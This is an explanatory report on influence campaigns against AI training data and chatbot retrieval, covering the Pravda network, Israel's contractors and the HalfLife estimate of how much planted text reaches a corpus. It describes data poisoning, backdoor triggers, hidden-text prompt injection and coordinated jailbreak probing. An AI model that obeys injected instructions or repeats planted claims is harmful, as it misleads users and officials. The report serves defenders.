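# Influence campaigns against AI training data and government AI systems: how they work and how to defend against them

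## Where outsiders can influence an AI system

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. They learn to do this from an enormous quantity of text, most of it from the public web. Since anyone can publish on the web, people outside AI companies have some influence over what models learn and what chatbots find when they search for an answer. An influence campaign against AI systems is an organised attempt to use that influence. A government, firm or political group plants text where it expects a model to pick it up, or questions a finished system repeatedly until its safeguards fail. LLM grooming is the publication of slanted or false text in bulk so that it reaches chatbots through their training or their web searches. Many researchers suspect the Pravda network, a large group of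 pro-Russian news sites, of doing this.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards agency's catalogue of attacks on AI, sorts attackers by what they can control. An outsider may control some of the training data, some of the documents and web pages that a system reads while it is running, or only the questions they type into it. The catalogue also lists control over the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Outsiders can change these in their own copy of an openly released model, but not ordinarily in the copy that a company or a ministry runs.

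### From a web page to an answer

Someone could publish an article falsely claiming that a country's health ministry has withdrawn its measles vaccine, or post the same claim in a comment under a genuine news story. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) treats open comment sections as a way to place text on pages that the attacker does not own.

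A web page can enter training data only after it is visited by a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. Many developers take their web text from Common Crawl, a public archive that grows with each new crawl. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 2.14 billion pages from two weeks of that month, 0.7 billion of them at addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also collect possible training material with their own crawlers, ClaudeBot and GPTBot. A site's owner can turn both away through robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers, and on 30 October 2026 Anthropic also began to honour a more general "no AI training" signal. These settings help publishers stay out of training data, but they don't stop a campaign from getting its pages in. If reputable sites opt out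 and campaign sites do not, the campaign sites make up a larger share of what remains.

The crawler saves the page's code, including its menus, cookie notices and adverts. An extraction program then tries to keep only the main text, so a sentence planted in a part of the page that the program discards is removed too.

AI companies next filter the data, but they rarely publish exactly what they train on, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. The clearest view of this stage comes from Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), who released a language model in *Olmo 3* together with its data and the full recipe. They started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. They used simple rules to remove pages from blocklisted addresses, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols, repetition or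 common spam phrases, and pages not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates cut that to 9.7 billion. A classifier, a small program that sorts documents, then scored each one for quality. The final mix drew on 3.15 billion web documents, with the best-scoring ones repeated up to seven times. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a report on another model, describes much the same sequence: extraction, a block on known malicious domains, a language filter, removal of duplicates, and scoring by a language model.

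None of the steps in the Olmo 3 recipe checks whether a statement is true. If the vaccine article is in fluent English and on a site that no blocklist names, it is filtered in the same way as any honest article. Posting copies of it on a hundred mirror sites may add little, because the duplicate removal catches near-identical documents on different domains that differ only in their headers or footers, and may reduce them to one document. It may well miss versions that have been rewritten.

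The remaining text is the pretraining corpus, from which a model first learns. Olmo 3's corpus contains about 5.9 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. During pretraining, the model adjusts its parameters to predict each next token in the corpus. From many sentences about France, for example, it learns to give "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is". In the same way, enough sentences saying the measles vaccine has been withdrawn can make "withdrawn" a likely word after "The measles vaccine has been".

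Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given an exam question, it may write another question instead of an answer. Post-training, a later and much smaller stage, turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions and rules. For example, the developer might train it on a request for a fraudulent email paired with a polite refusal. Vassilev and colleagues describe pretraining as using huge quantities of low-quality raw web text, while post-training uses small sets of carefully written answers and human comparisons.

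Outsiders have much less influence over post-training. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) observe that most post-training data comes from private sources, so an attacker generally needs someone inside the company. They describe one way around this. Some developers train their models on users' ratings of answers, so a coordinated group could prompt a chatbot to give slanted answers and then rate them thumbs-up. They raise this as a possibility, not as something they have seen.

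The developer then builds the finished model into a product. Many products add retrieval, which means fetching web pages or documents when a user asks a question so that the model can use them in its answer. For example, a chatbot with retrieval might answer a question about this week's vaccination rules by running a search and reading several pages first. Anthropic and OpenAI use separate robots for retrieval and for collecting training data. Anthropic's Claude-SearchBot improves its search results, and Claude-User opens pages in response to users' questions. OpenAI's equivalents are OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User. A site can therefore be closed to training but open to search, or the reverse.

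Finally, someone asks the system, "Is the measles vaccine still available?" The model receives the developer's standing instructions, the question and any retrieved pages as one run of text, and it answers from that text and from what it learned in training. The false claim can therefore come from training, perhaps a year earlier, or from a page the system retrieved seconds before answering. A defender who finds the claim in an answer has to work out which, because the two cases need largely different remedies.

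### How the points of entry differ for a defender

Data poisoning is placing text in training data to change how the resulting model behaves. The vaccine article is an example if its publisher wrote it so that future chatbots would repeat it. Poisoning can aim to give a model a general slant, as in that case, or a backdoor, which is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A coding assistant with a backdoor might write sound programs for most users but leave a security hole when a user's files contain a certain odd phrase. Banerjee and Aarne worry less about a general slant, since an evaluator can expose it by asking about the subject many times. A backdoor can stay hidden in any test that lacks the trigger.

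Planting text this way is slow. Ettinger and colleagues released a model near the end of 2025 but used no web crawl from after 31 December 2024, so an article first published in January 2025 could not have entered the training data through Common Crawl. *JoyAI-LLM Flash*, a 2026 report, gives October 2025 as the end of its crawl data, a shorter delay but still months long. Success is also uncertain because, as Graf and colleagues stress, site owners decide who can post, crawler operators decide what to save, and developers decide what to filter, and the attacker directly controls almost none of this. The useful quantity for a defender is the inclusion probability, the chance that one attempt to plant text ends with that text in the final corpus. If a thousand planted comments put two documents into the corpus, the inclusion probability is 0.2 per cent.

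Once a model has been trained on the text, the effect is hard to remove. An engineer cannot simply delete the claim, because its effect is spread across parameters that also encode everything else. Graf and colleagues warn that a real fix may mean retraining from scratch. Training the base model for the larger version of Olmo 3, which is small next to the leading companies' models, took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialised processors. Further post-training takes less computing and can suppress an obvious slant, but subtler patterns often persist, according to Banerjee and Aarne. The best time to act is therefore before training, and this makes it useful to record each piece of data's provenance, meaning where it came from, when it was collected and how it was changed. An entry might show that a page came from a given address on 3 May 2026 and lost its comment section during extraction.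 Without such records, a developer who learns of a campaign cannot easily tell which documents to leave out next time.

A retrieved page can shape an answer as soon as a search tool finds it, and one page may be enough if few others cover the subject. A subject with few reliable pages is called a data void, and whoever publishes on it dominates the results. In the first hours of a rumour about a village's water supply, for example, the only pages that mention that supply may be the ones that started the rumour. Whoever runs the system can respond quickly by blocking the page's address or limiting searches to an approved list, and the next answer will no longer draw on the page. The model does not need retraining because the page never changed it. However, a publisher can get around a block by moving the same text to a new address, which the defender then has to find and block.

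Retrieved pages can carry hidden instructions as well as false claims. In a prompt injection, a model follows instructions that someone has hidden in the content it reads, as if its user had given them. A page about vaccine side effects might include white text on a white background that orders the model to say the ministry has withdrawn the vaccine. Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection to distinguish it from attacks that users type in themselves. The attack works because nothing in the single run of text described above firmly separates material to read from instructions to follow. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares the model to an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper that a stranger can persuade to misuse its powers. Developers can train models to give less weight to instructions inside documents,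 and they can mark which text is data, but the NCSC regards these as additions to a technology that does not itself distinguish data from instructions. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, reports the agency's view that the risk will remain and that no product can fully remove it. Blocking one page leaves attackers free to use the technique on others, so the practical defence is to limit what a system can do after it has read something hostile.

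Anyone with an account, and often anyone at all, can type into the question box. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, a chatbot that has refused to give a user instructions for making a poison might give them when the user asks for them as a scene in a novel. Unlike planted text, a jailbreak affects only the conversation in which someone uses it. It becomes a wider problem in a probing campaign, a coordinated series of attempts on a deployed system in which people record what works so that others can reuse it. For example, people using twenty accounts might try fifty wordings of a forbidden request from each account on a tax office's chatbot and enter the results in a shared spreadsheet.

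A jailbreak works until the developer patches it. Rando and colleagues note that developers often respond quickly to a reported attack by adding a filter or training the model further against that specific attack. Such a narrow patch may not stop a close variant. But jailbreaks are easier to detect than planted text, because every attempt passes through the developer's own system and can leave a trace in its logs. Planted text sits on other people's websites, and a developer may first hear of it from a journalist.

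### Why government systems are worth targeting

A government AI system is an AI model that public officials use in their work or that a public body offers to citizens, such as GenAI.mil, the US military's AI platform, or a chatbot that answers questions about benefits. These systems are valuable targets because people rely on them. Banerjee and Aarne cite figures from the consultancy Ernst & Young that 64 per cent of US federal employees use AI daily or several times a week. An official who asks about a foreign dispute may paste part of the answer into a briefing, and the minister who reads it sees neither the chatbot nor the web page behind the answer. The attacker does not need to break into a government network. As Vassilev and colleagues explain, many applications rest on a small number of underlying models and share their weaknesses, so text planted to influence the general public can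 reach a ministry too. Banerjee and Aarne also describe a hypothetical scenario in which briefings systematically favour an adversary's interests. Prompt injection is a more immediate concern for smaller public bodies. In *Prompt Injections* (2026), the Center for Internet Security judges it a likely growing threat to US state, local, tribal and territorial governments because so many of them have adopted AI tools.

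### The defender's tasks in order

No single organisation can guard every point where outsiders can influence an AI system. The developer controls the training data and the model, search operators influence which pages appear in results, and a public body controls how it sets up and monitors its own system. Between them they have eight tasks, and they can use the early ones to decide where to spend effort on the later ones.

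1. Identify who is running campaigns and what they want, which shows which subjects and languages to watch.
2. Estimate whether planted text will reach the training data.
3. Estimate how much the text that gets through changes a model.
4. Screen the data and document its provenance before training, while removal is still cheap.
5. Measure what chatbots say on the targeted subjects, and find out whether a false claim comes from training or from retrieval.
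6. Prepare a government system before it goes into use, by deciding which pages it may read and which actions it may take.
7. Detect repeated probing of the running system and slow it down.
8. Respond to a confirmed campaign by blocking pages, patching safeguards and correcting the record, with a named organisation responsible for each.

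## Identify who is running campaigns and what they want

There is good public evidence about who is planting text, and why, for two governments. Researchers and European officials traced a large pro-Russian network to the company that runs it, and US law required Israel's contractors to publish their agreements. Much less is public about companies, domestic political groups and protesters. Investigators can often identify an operator without being able to prove that it is writing for AI systems, so a defender should judge the evidence for each claim separately.

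### Russia: the Pravda network

The Pravda network consists of more than 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material in more than eighty languages. *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, describes a largely automated process that takes articles from Russian state media and posts from Telegram, translates them and publishes them on sites tailored to individual countries. In March 2026 the network's five largest sources were the news outlets TASS, RIA Novosti, Lenta, Komsomolskaya Pravda and RT. The EU has banned several of these, so the network also helps their content reach European readers despite the bans.

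On 3 February 2026, for example, twenty of the sites and nine Telegram channels carried a story claiming that Ukraine's President Zelenskyy had told the Belgian prime minister by phone that the situation at the front was catastrophic. The posts pointed to the website of a local Belgian radio station that normally covers entertainment. No other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet reported the call, and DFRLab concludes that it probably never took place.

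VIGINUM, the French government's disinformation watchdog, exposed the network in 2024 under the name Portal Kombat and attributed it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea. In July 2025 the EU sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision amending Decision (CFSP) 2024/2643 concerning restrictive measures* (2025) states that TigerWeb runs Portal Kombat and that Shevchenko is responsible for carrying out or supporting policies attributable to the Russian government. The attribution to TigerWeb is strong, but the entry on Shevchenko does not state who pays the company, who chooses the subjects or what the network costs.

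The widely cited figure of about 3.6 million articles published by the network in 2024 is an extrapolation by the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation. According to Techdirt's *Automated 'Pravda' Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*, the group estimated a rate of around 20,000 articles every 48 hours, or about 3.65 million a year. The group's own press release gives a more cautious figure of at least 3 million. Many of these articles are translations or copies of one another, so the network publishes far fewer separate stories than articles.

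Few people seem to read the network's sites. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that most of the pages get fewer than 1,000 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project found that the sites had poor formatting, unreliable scrolling and no search function. These faults would drive away human readers but matter little to a crawler, which needs only text and links. The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) therefore concluded that the network "appears" to exist to flood language models, a practice it called LLM grooming. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), which found the network's pages in Common Crawl, calls that purpose almost certain.

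The inference is reasonable, but other explanations fit the same facts. Cheap automation produces ugly websites whatever their purpose. If TigerWeb's client pays for volume, the company has little reason to make the sites pleasant to use. A false story on twenty sites can also mislead people who find it through a search engine, because several outlets seem to have confirmed it. The operator may want to be paid for volume and to mislead search users, as well as to influence chatbots.

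Defenders do not need to know what the operator intended, because crawlers and search tools can collect the pages either way. Knowing which subjects the network covers is more useful. Its recent articles on Ukraine focus on the peace talks, the state of the front and the country's supposedly imminent defeat, and the story about the phone call appeared in eleven languages. A team checking a chatbot for this network's influence should ask it about those subjects in Romanian and Greek as well as English.

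### Israel: Clock Tower X

The US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people who try to influence US policy or public opinion for a foreign client to register, disclose their agreements and label their material. As a result, anyone can read much of what Israel ordered from Clock Tower X, a firm run by Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign. The firm filed new samples of its material every two or three days in July 2026, according to the Department of Justice's public register.

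In the first contract, from autumn 2025, the firm promised "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations", Responsible Statecraft reported. GPT is the name of OpenAI's family of models, but the clause appears to use it for chatbots in general. The firm would publish material meant to change how chatbots present Israel. Responsible Statecraft is the magazine of the Quincy Institute, a think tank critical of Israeli policy, but the clause comes from the firm's own filing.

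Chatbots were only one part of a large publicity campaign. *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (Shaw, 2025) reports that Clock Tower X was also to make at least 100 videos, graphics and other pieces a month, plus 5,000 variants, with 80 per cent of the work tailored to young people. It was to deliver 50 million paid views a month and place pro-Israel messages with Salem Media, a conservative Christian broadcaster. The filings give the purpose as combating antisemitism in the United States. Quincy Institute's *The Eighth Front* describes the wider aim as winning back support for Israel among evangelicals, conservatives and young Americans.

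#### What Israel is paying for

Clock Tower X's first contract was worth $6 million. A December 2025 filing raised the value to $9 million, Poulson reports in *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager*. In June 2026, the firm filed an order from Havas, the advertising group through which Israel pays it (Clock Tower X, 2026). The order lists seven monthly payments of $4.5 million from April to October 2026, a total of $31.5 million.

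News reports now put the total at $46.5 million. The filings add up to that only if the $9 million was added to the original $6 million, and Poulson's account suggests that it replaced the $6 million instead. However, The Intercept's *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* (2026) found that the firm had already received more than $15 million, which fits the larger total.

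This money paid for more than influencing chatbots. The June order describes every payment only as digital advertising. The Intercept traced $6 million of the earlier money to SparkFire, a company that holds AI-written text conversations with Americans. Just under $5 million went to a Republican strategist's firm for media placement, consulting, polling and advertising, and more than $500,000 paid for adverts with a Salem subsidiary. None of these accounts gives a separate figure for the websites.

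Some coverage obscures this difference. Drop Site's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the $46.5 million as a contract to influence chatbots. The headline of Ynet's *Israel to spend over half a billion shekels* links that much larger sum to ChatGPT, but the sum appears to be the 545 million shekels that Israel set aside for all public diplomacy.

#### The websites and their labels

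Clock Tower X has set up at least eleven websites, each with its own theme. Paxpoint presents Israel as a country seeking peace, Allyvia argues that the alliance with Israel benefits Americans, and Justorium defends the legality of Israel's military actions. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reports that the team designed the first nine with help from Market Brew, a search-modelling company in which Parscale's firm invests. Market Brew built an imitation AI platform and tested whether it drew on the sites. Well-sourced, tightly structured text with a factual tone did best.

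Most of the sites attract only a few hundred visitors a month, according to Drop Site. Low readership is a large part of the evidence that the Pravda network is aimed at machines, but for Clock Tower X it only supports what the contract already states.

Evidence of success is mixed. Parscale's team told Axios that popular AI systems were using the sites but gave no data. When Axios asked ChatGPT a question using wording from one of the sites, the answer cited none of them. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* also reports failing to get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite the network. But when Drop Site asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, whether closer military cooperation with Israel benefits the United States, it answered "Yes" and gave Allyvia as its top source. These tests show that the sites can appear as sources in AI answers, but reporters ran too few to estimate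 how often that happens.

Parscale told the Washington Examiner that his filings already disclose all of the work, and he denied running a foreign influence campaign. He said the sites correct false claims by Iran and that their content agrees with established US policy. He called it "ethical and critical" to make sure AI systems represent accurate information.

The sites carry the label that the law requires. In Clock Tower X's filings, the label states that the material is "distributed by Clock Tower X LLC on behalf of the State of Israel". But it is at the bottom of the page. The Intercept points out that a chatbot's user would have to ask for sources, click through to the site and scroll down to see it.

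Not all chatbots pass the label on. When Drop Site asked chatbots for the latest news from Paxpoint, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned the Israeli connection, while Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot did not. This was an easy test because the question named the site. Someone who asks a general question about Gaza has no reason to wonder who runs Paxpoint, and a chatbot may combine Paxpoint's text with material from several other pages.

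### Israel: the Hanover Institute

In August 2026 a second contractor for Israel, the firm Piro, began publishing on a site that looks like an American think tank. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) describes the site, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which Piro created for the Israeli Government Advertising Agency. Piro has received $900,000 for its work. The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026) counted 124 reports, totaling more than 560,000 words, published in nine days.

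Many reports have titles that someone might type into a chatbot, such as "What is the Current Situation in the Gaza Strip?" They have footnotes and a neutral tone but no named authors. Responsible Statecraft ran twelve of them through GPTZero, a program that tries to recognise AI-written text, and it flagged all twelve. Such programs can make mistakes, but the speed of publication also suggests that the reports were written with AI. A small notice at the bottom of the site names Piro and the Israeli agency.

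Piro's agreement, unlike Clock Tower X's, does not state that the work is meant to influence AI. The Jerusalem Post (2026) quotes the filing as promising strategic communications and media relations. The evidence that the reports are aimed at AI systems is their format and Piro's advertising, which offers "content engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility". Co-founder Daniel Rosenberg says the firm's work for Israel puts accurate, sourced facts on the public record and counters misinformation. Some reports do contradict the Israeli government. For example, Prime Minister Netanyahu has promoted the theory that foreign funding of universities explains antisemitic incidents, and one report calls the evidence for it weak.

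### Companies

Israel's contractors were using a commercial technique called generative engine optimisation, which means writing and arranging web pages so that chatbots are more likely to find and repeat them. It grew out of search engine optimisation, which aims to make pages rank high in Google.

Suppose a hotel chain wants chatbots to recommend it to families visiting Lisbon. Its consultant asks several chatbots for family hotels there and notes which pages they cite. The consultant then publishes a page with that question as its title, followed by a direct answer, a table of prices and links to reviews. A month later, the consultant asks the chatbots again to see whether the answers have changed.

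Piro sells this kind of service to brands as "AI Story Optimization". In a post quoted by Responsible Statecraft, Rosenberg wrote that most brands do not know how chatbots put together answers about their products, and that Piro had spent months working it out. The post shows that a market exists, but a seller's description of its own product is poor evidence that the product works. Market Brew's tests are also weak evidence because they ran on an imitation platform. A page that does well there may do badly with ChatGPT, whose search and ranking methods OpenAI can change at any time.

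A more aggressive sales method is indirect prompt injection. A kettle manufacturer could hide an instruction in its product page telling any AI system to rank its kettle first. Shoppers wouldn't see that instruction, whereas visitors to the hotel's page can read everything the chatbot reads and judge it for themselves. The technique is well understood, but nobody has a reliable figure for how many sellers use it or how often it changes a recommendation.

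Commercial campaigns are also harder to see than Israel's. FARA applies to work for foreign clients, so a domestic hotel chain does not have to give the Justice Department its contract or put a FARA label on its pages. The best-documented campaigns may therefore not be the most common.

### Political groups and protesters

People with the skills to run these campaigns already work in US party politics. The Intercept found that 14 of the 18 members of Clock Tower X's team on the Israeli contract were staff of Convergence Media, a campaign strategy firm led by the Republican strategist Mike Shields. Parscale, who also works on the contract, still raises money for Republican campaigns. They could offer the same service to a candidate or a domestic lobby.

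There is little evidence that anyone has bought this work for a domestic campaign. Craig Holman, a lobbying expert at the campaign group Public Citizen, told the Washington Examiner that he had never heard of any other lobbying interest, foreign or domestic, manipulating search results in this way. His experience suggests that the practice was new or well hidden in American lobbying, but it can't rule out domestic use, especially where no law requires a campaign to describe the work.

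Advocacy groups are hard to classify because publishing arguments is their normal work. A group that opposes a new motorway may put fifty pages about it on its own site, and a crawler will collect them. To show that the group was targeting chatbots, an investigator would need further evidence, such as a contract, a consultant's test results or a set of apparently unrelated sites with the same owner.

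Protesters may want to make a model worse rather than change what it says about a particular subject. For example, an author who objects to AI companies using her books without payment could fill her website with plausible nonsense for crawlers to collect. Monitoring a model's answers on political topics would miss this, although a filter for low-quality text might catch her pages. There isn't enough public evidence to estimate how many people do this with text, or to tell whether they have damaged any model.

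### The dispute over what counts as an attack

The people who run optimisation campaigns say that they are just publishing. Scott Stouffer, Market Brew's founder, told Axios that nobody can persuade an AI system directly. In his view, a publisher can only organise and source its information so that a system is more likely to retrieve it. This argument has some force, because writing for machines is not enough to make something an attack. A health ministry uses the same technique when it rewrites its vaccine page so that chatbots quote it correctly.

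Critics reply that the Israeli campaign exploits a system that people trust for neutral information. OECD's *Israel Funds AI Chatbot Manipulation Campaign to Influence Gaza War Narratives* (2026), an entry in a database of harm involving AI, classes Clock Tower X's work as an "AI incident", meaning that harm has occurred. The entry is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official view. In September 2025, OECD's *Israeli Government Uses AI to Promote Pro-Israel Narratives* (2025) classed the same plan as only a "hazard", because no one had yet reported harm. The change therefore depended on whether the campaign had affected chatbots' answers, and the evidence for that is still mixed.

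Much of the disagreement is about disclosure. Anyone who visits Parscale's sites can learn who paid for them, but he built the sites for chatbots, whose users usually see an answer and not the page. The chatbot's developer shares the blame when the answer omits the sponsor. Still, a publisher who wanted chatbot users to know the sponsor could name it in the first sentence of every article, where a model would be more likely to pick it up than at the foot of the page.

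A campaign can mislead even if everything it publishes is true. Clock Tower X's eleven sites have different names and apparently different missions, so a chatbot that finds the same argument on three of them may wrongly treat them as three independent sources that agree.

### How to sort a case

A defender can postpone the argument over the word "attack" and ask three practical questions about each case.

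1. Is the sponsor covert or disclosed? A label counts for less if it does not reach the person reading the chatbot's answer.
2. Are the claims false, or merely slanted? This needs checking claim by claim, since one campaign can contain both. The Hanover Institute cites a real poll in which 47 per cent of Israeli Jews called their army the world's most moral, which is selective but not invented. By contrast, the Quincy Institute quotes a video sent out in the texting campaign that dismisses Gaza's bombs, starvation and collapsed buildings as "all fabricated content". As a general claim, that is false.
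3. Is the material aimed at machines, or would it exist anyway? A contract is the best evidence. A supplier's advertising or tests come next, and an odd page design or low readership is weaker.

Applied to the cases above, the questions give these results:

| Case | Sponsor | Claims | Aimed at machines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda network | Covert: the sites pose as news portals | False and slanted | Probably, judging by design and readership |
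| Clock Tower X | Disclosed in footers and filings, behind separate brands | Mostly slanted, some false | Yes, for the websites: the contract says so |
| Hanover Institute | Disclosed in a small notice on an imitation think tank | Selective | Probably, judging by format and Piro's advertising |
| Hotel chain's page (invented example) | Disclosed | Favourable to the hotel | Yes |
| Kettle maker's hidden text (invented example) | Brand disclosed, instruction concealed | An instruction, not a claim | Yes |

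Asking the last question also keeps defenders from treating every propaganda site as an attack on AI. Lawfare, a national security publication, describes seven news-style sites linked to the Pentagon. One of them, Pishtaz News, writes in Farsi about Iran's military and economy, and another, Entorno Diario, wrote in Spanish and English for Latin America. Going by this description, the sites are meant for human readers in particular regions, and any effect on chatbots would be a by-product. Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that spreads state media, also seems to be aimed at human readers. DFRLab found that many of its pages load in a way that Common Crawl's crawler cannot read, and a publisher writing for that crawler would have avoided this.

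Other campaigns use AI but do not necessarily target it. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one banned operation was a think tank based in Israel that used real researchers' names. Its operators worked covertly and used a chatbot, but neither fact shows that they hoped to change what chatbots say.

Covert sites with false claims deserve attention first because they can mislead a chatbot's users, whoever the sites were meant for. When a source is slanted but discloses its sponsor, the main task is to make sure the answer names the sponsor and also draws on other sources. A page like the hotel's needs only the caution that any advertisement deserves.

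## Estimate whether planted text will reach the training data

A campaign can publish many articles without getting any into a model's training data, because most crawled pages never reach the final corpus. Olmo 3's developers trained on about one in eighty of the archived documents they started with, although many of the rest were duplicates. A defender needs to estimate how much of a campaign's text will get through before deciding how much effort to put into countering it.

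### The HalfLife formula

Graf and colleagues devised a method for making this estimate, which they call HalfLife. It multiplies three probabilities:

inclusion = injectable × captured × not filtered

*Injectable* is the chance that an outsider can place text on a given page. *Captured* is the chance that the text remains after a crawler saves the page and an extraction program reduces it to plain text. *Not filtered* is the chance that the page then passes the developer's filters. The second and third probabilities each cover only pages that passed the previous step. If any of the three is zero, planted text cannot reach the training data by that route.

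They applied the formula to public comments. For the first factor, they searched 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl by Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4 per cent of them. For the second, they used saved copies of pages with comments to avoid posting anything on real websites. They replaced the comments with planted ones averaging 37.5 words and ran the extraction program used for Olmo 3. The planted text survived in 71.9 per cent of cases. They then put the pages through Olmo 3's filters, and 5.5 per cent passed.

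0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent

The 5.5 per cent combines three filters from the Olmo 3 recipe: the simple rules, the English filter and the quality classifier. Starting from 100,000 crawled pages, the figures work out like this:

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
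| Page passes the simple rules | 28.8% | 704 |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 134 |

Suppose an attacker wants 250 documents in the corpus, the number that researchers at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute found sufficient to plant a backdoor. If each attempt has a 0.0013 chance of success, the attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting software.

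However, most of those "attempts" would involve no comment. The first factor covers every crawled page, so about 184,000 of the 190,000 pages would have nowhere to post, and the attacker's software would skip them. On pages that do have comments, the inclusion probability is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4 per cent, so 250 documents would take only about 6,300 successful comments. A defender who has counted a campaign's comments should use the 4 per cent figure. If a developer finds 10,000 of them on separate pages, it should expect around 400 to reach a corpus like Olmo 3's.

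### Why the filters miss planted comments

The filters score whole pages, so a planted comment under a well-written article is usually kept or discarded with the article. Several of the results fit this explanation. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2 per cent of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. Graf and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4.1 rewrite planted comments over several rounds, telling it each time which had failed, but the comments did not survive significantly more often. Rewording a comment makes little difference if the filter is mostly scoring the article above it.

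Removing duplicate documents did not help either, because the same comment under a thousand different articles produces a thousand different documents. Ettinger and colleagues describe how Olmo 3's developers also removed passages that recur across documents, but that step targets passages much longer than a typical comment.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini on pages that had already passed the filters. A claim that one company's product was better than another's survived in 65.3 per cent of documents. Strings of random characters survived in only 1.2 per cent, and the trigger phrase for a backdoor in 6.7 per cent. Rewriting seems to protect much better against backdoors than against a general slant, because the model tends to remove odd phrases as errors but keep fluent claims,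 even false ones.

### How far to trust the estimate

The simulation probably overstates an attacker's chances in one respect, because it treats every page with comments as open to anyone. Many sites require an account. In a larger count by Graf and colleagues, 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23 per cent, let people post without one. Spam filters and moderators would also delete some comments before a crawler arrived, and a saved copy of a page doesn't show whether the site has either. But a real attacker would not choose pages at random, and could largely avoid the filter that removes six pages in ten by posting only on English-language sites.

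Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 per cent of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's 0.067 per cent share of the documents available for Olmo 3. But 0.13 per cent is an upper limit, because an attacker would reach it only by commenting on every page Common Crawl visits that has comments.

The estimate also applies to only one set of filters. A developer building a multilingual model would drop the English filter, which would raise the inclusion probability to about 0.33 per cent if everything else stayed the same. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a different process for another language model. Its developers combined pages from outside suppliers with a selected part of Common Crawl, 245 billion pages in all, and sorted them into general English, science, code and mathematics. Each group had its own filters, and the mathematics pages went through no quality classifier.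 A planted comment might never appear in that selection, or it might be on a page that goes through a weaker filter than Olmo 3's.

A developer can replace these figures with its own by inserting marked test comments into saved pages, running its normal process and counting how many remain. Outsiders cannot run this test when a company keeps its filters secret. For that company's models, 0.13 per cent is only a rough indication that the chance of planted text reaching the training data is small but not negligible.

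### Why advertisements fail as a route

Text planted in online advertisements is unlikely to reach training data through Common Crawl. Ad networks place advertisements automatically, so anyone who pays can put text on thousands of sites without the owners seeing it first. But the page that Common Crawl saves contains only an empty slot and a script that fetches an advertisement when a browser runs it, and Common Crawl's crawler does not run scripts. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 saved pages. Nearly 93 per cent were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement.

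The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, as some other crawlers do. Most of the ad slots filled, but usually with a frame from another site, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the page's own text. About 6 per cent of the slots put text on the page itself. In those the researchers inspected, the text was either Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray code, never an advertiser's words.

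*Captured* is therefore effectively zero for automatically placed advertisements, however large the budget. Israel's contractor Clock Tower X received millions for digital advertising, which may reach human readers but, if placed automatically, is unlikely to reach a training corpus. The result does not extend to sponsored articles, which Graf and colleagues left out because a site's owner approves each one. A sponsored article is ordinary text on the page, so a crawler can save it like any other article.

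### What auditors have found in real archives

A campaign that owns its websites can publish its text there without relying on other sites' comment sections, so the first factor is 1. The remaining factors are whether crawlers save its pages and whether filters keep them. In its April 2026 audit, DFRLab checked whether Common Crawl had saved pages from the Pravda network's English-language site. Common Crawl's whole archive held 37 of the site's articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site helps crawlers by publishing a sitemap, a directory of its pages, and DFRLab suspects that Common Crawl's software had also begun to rank the site as more valuable.

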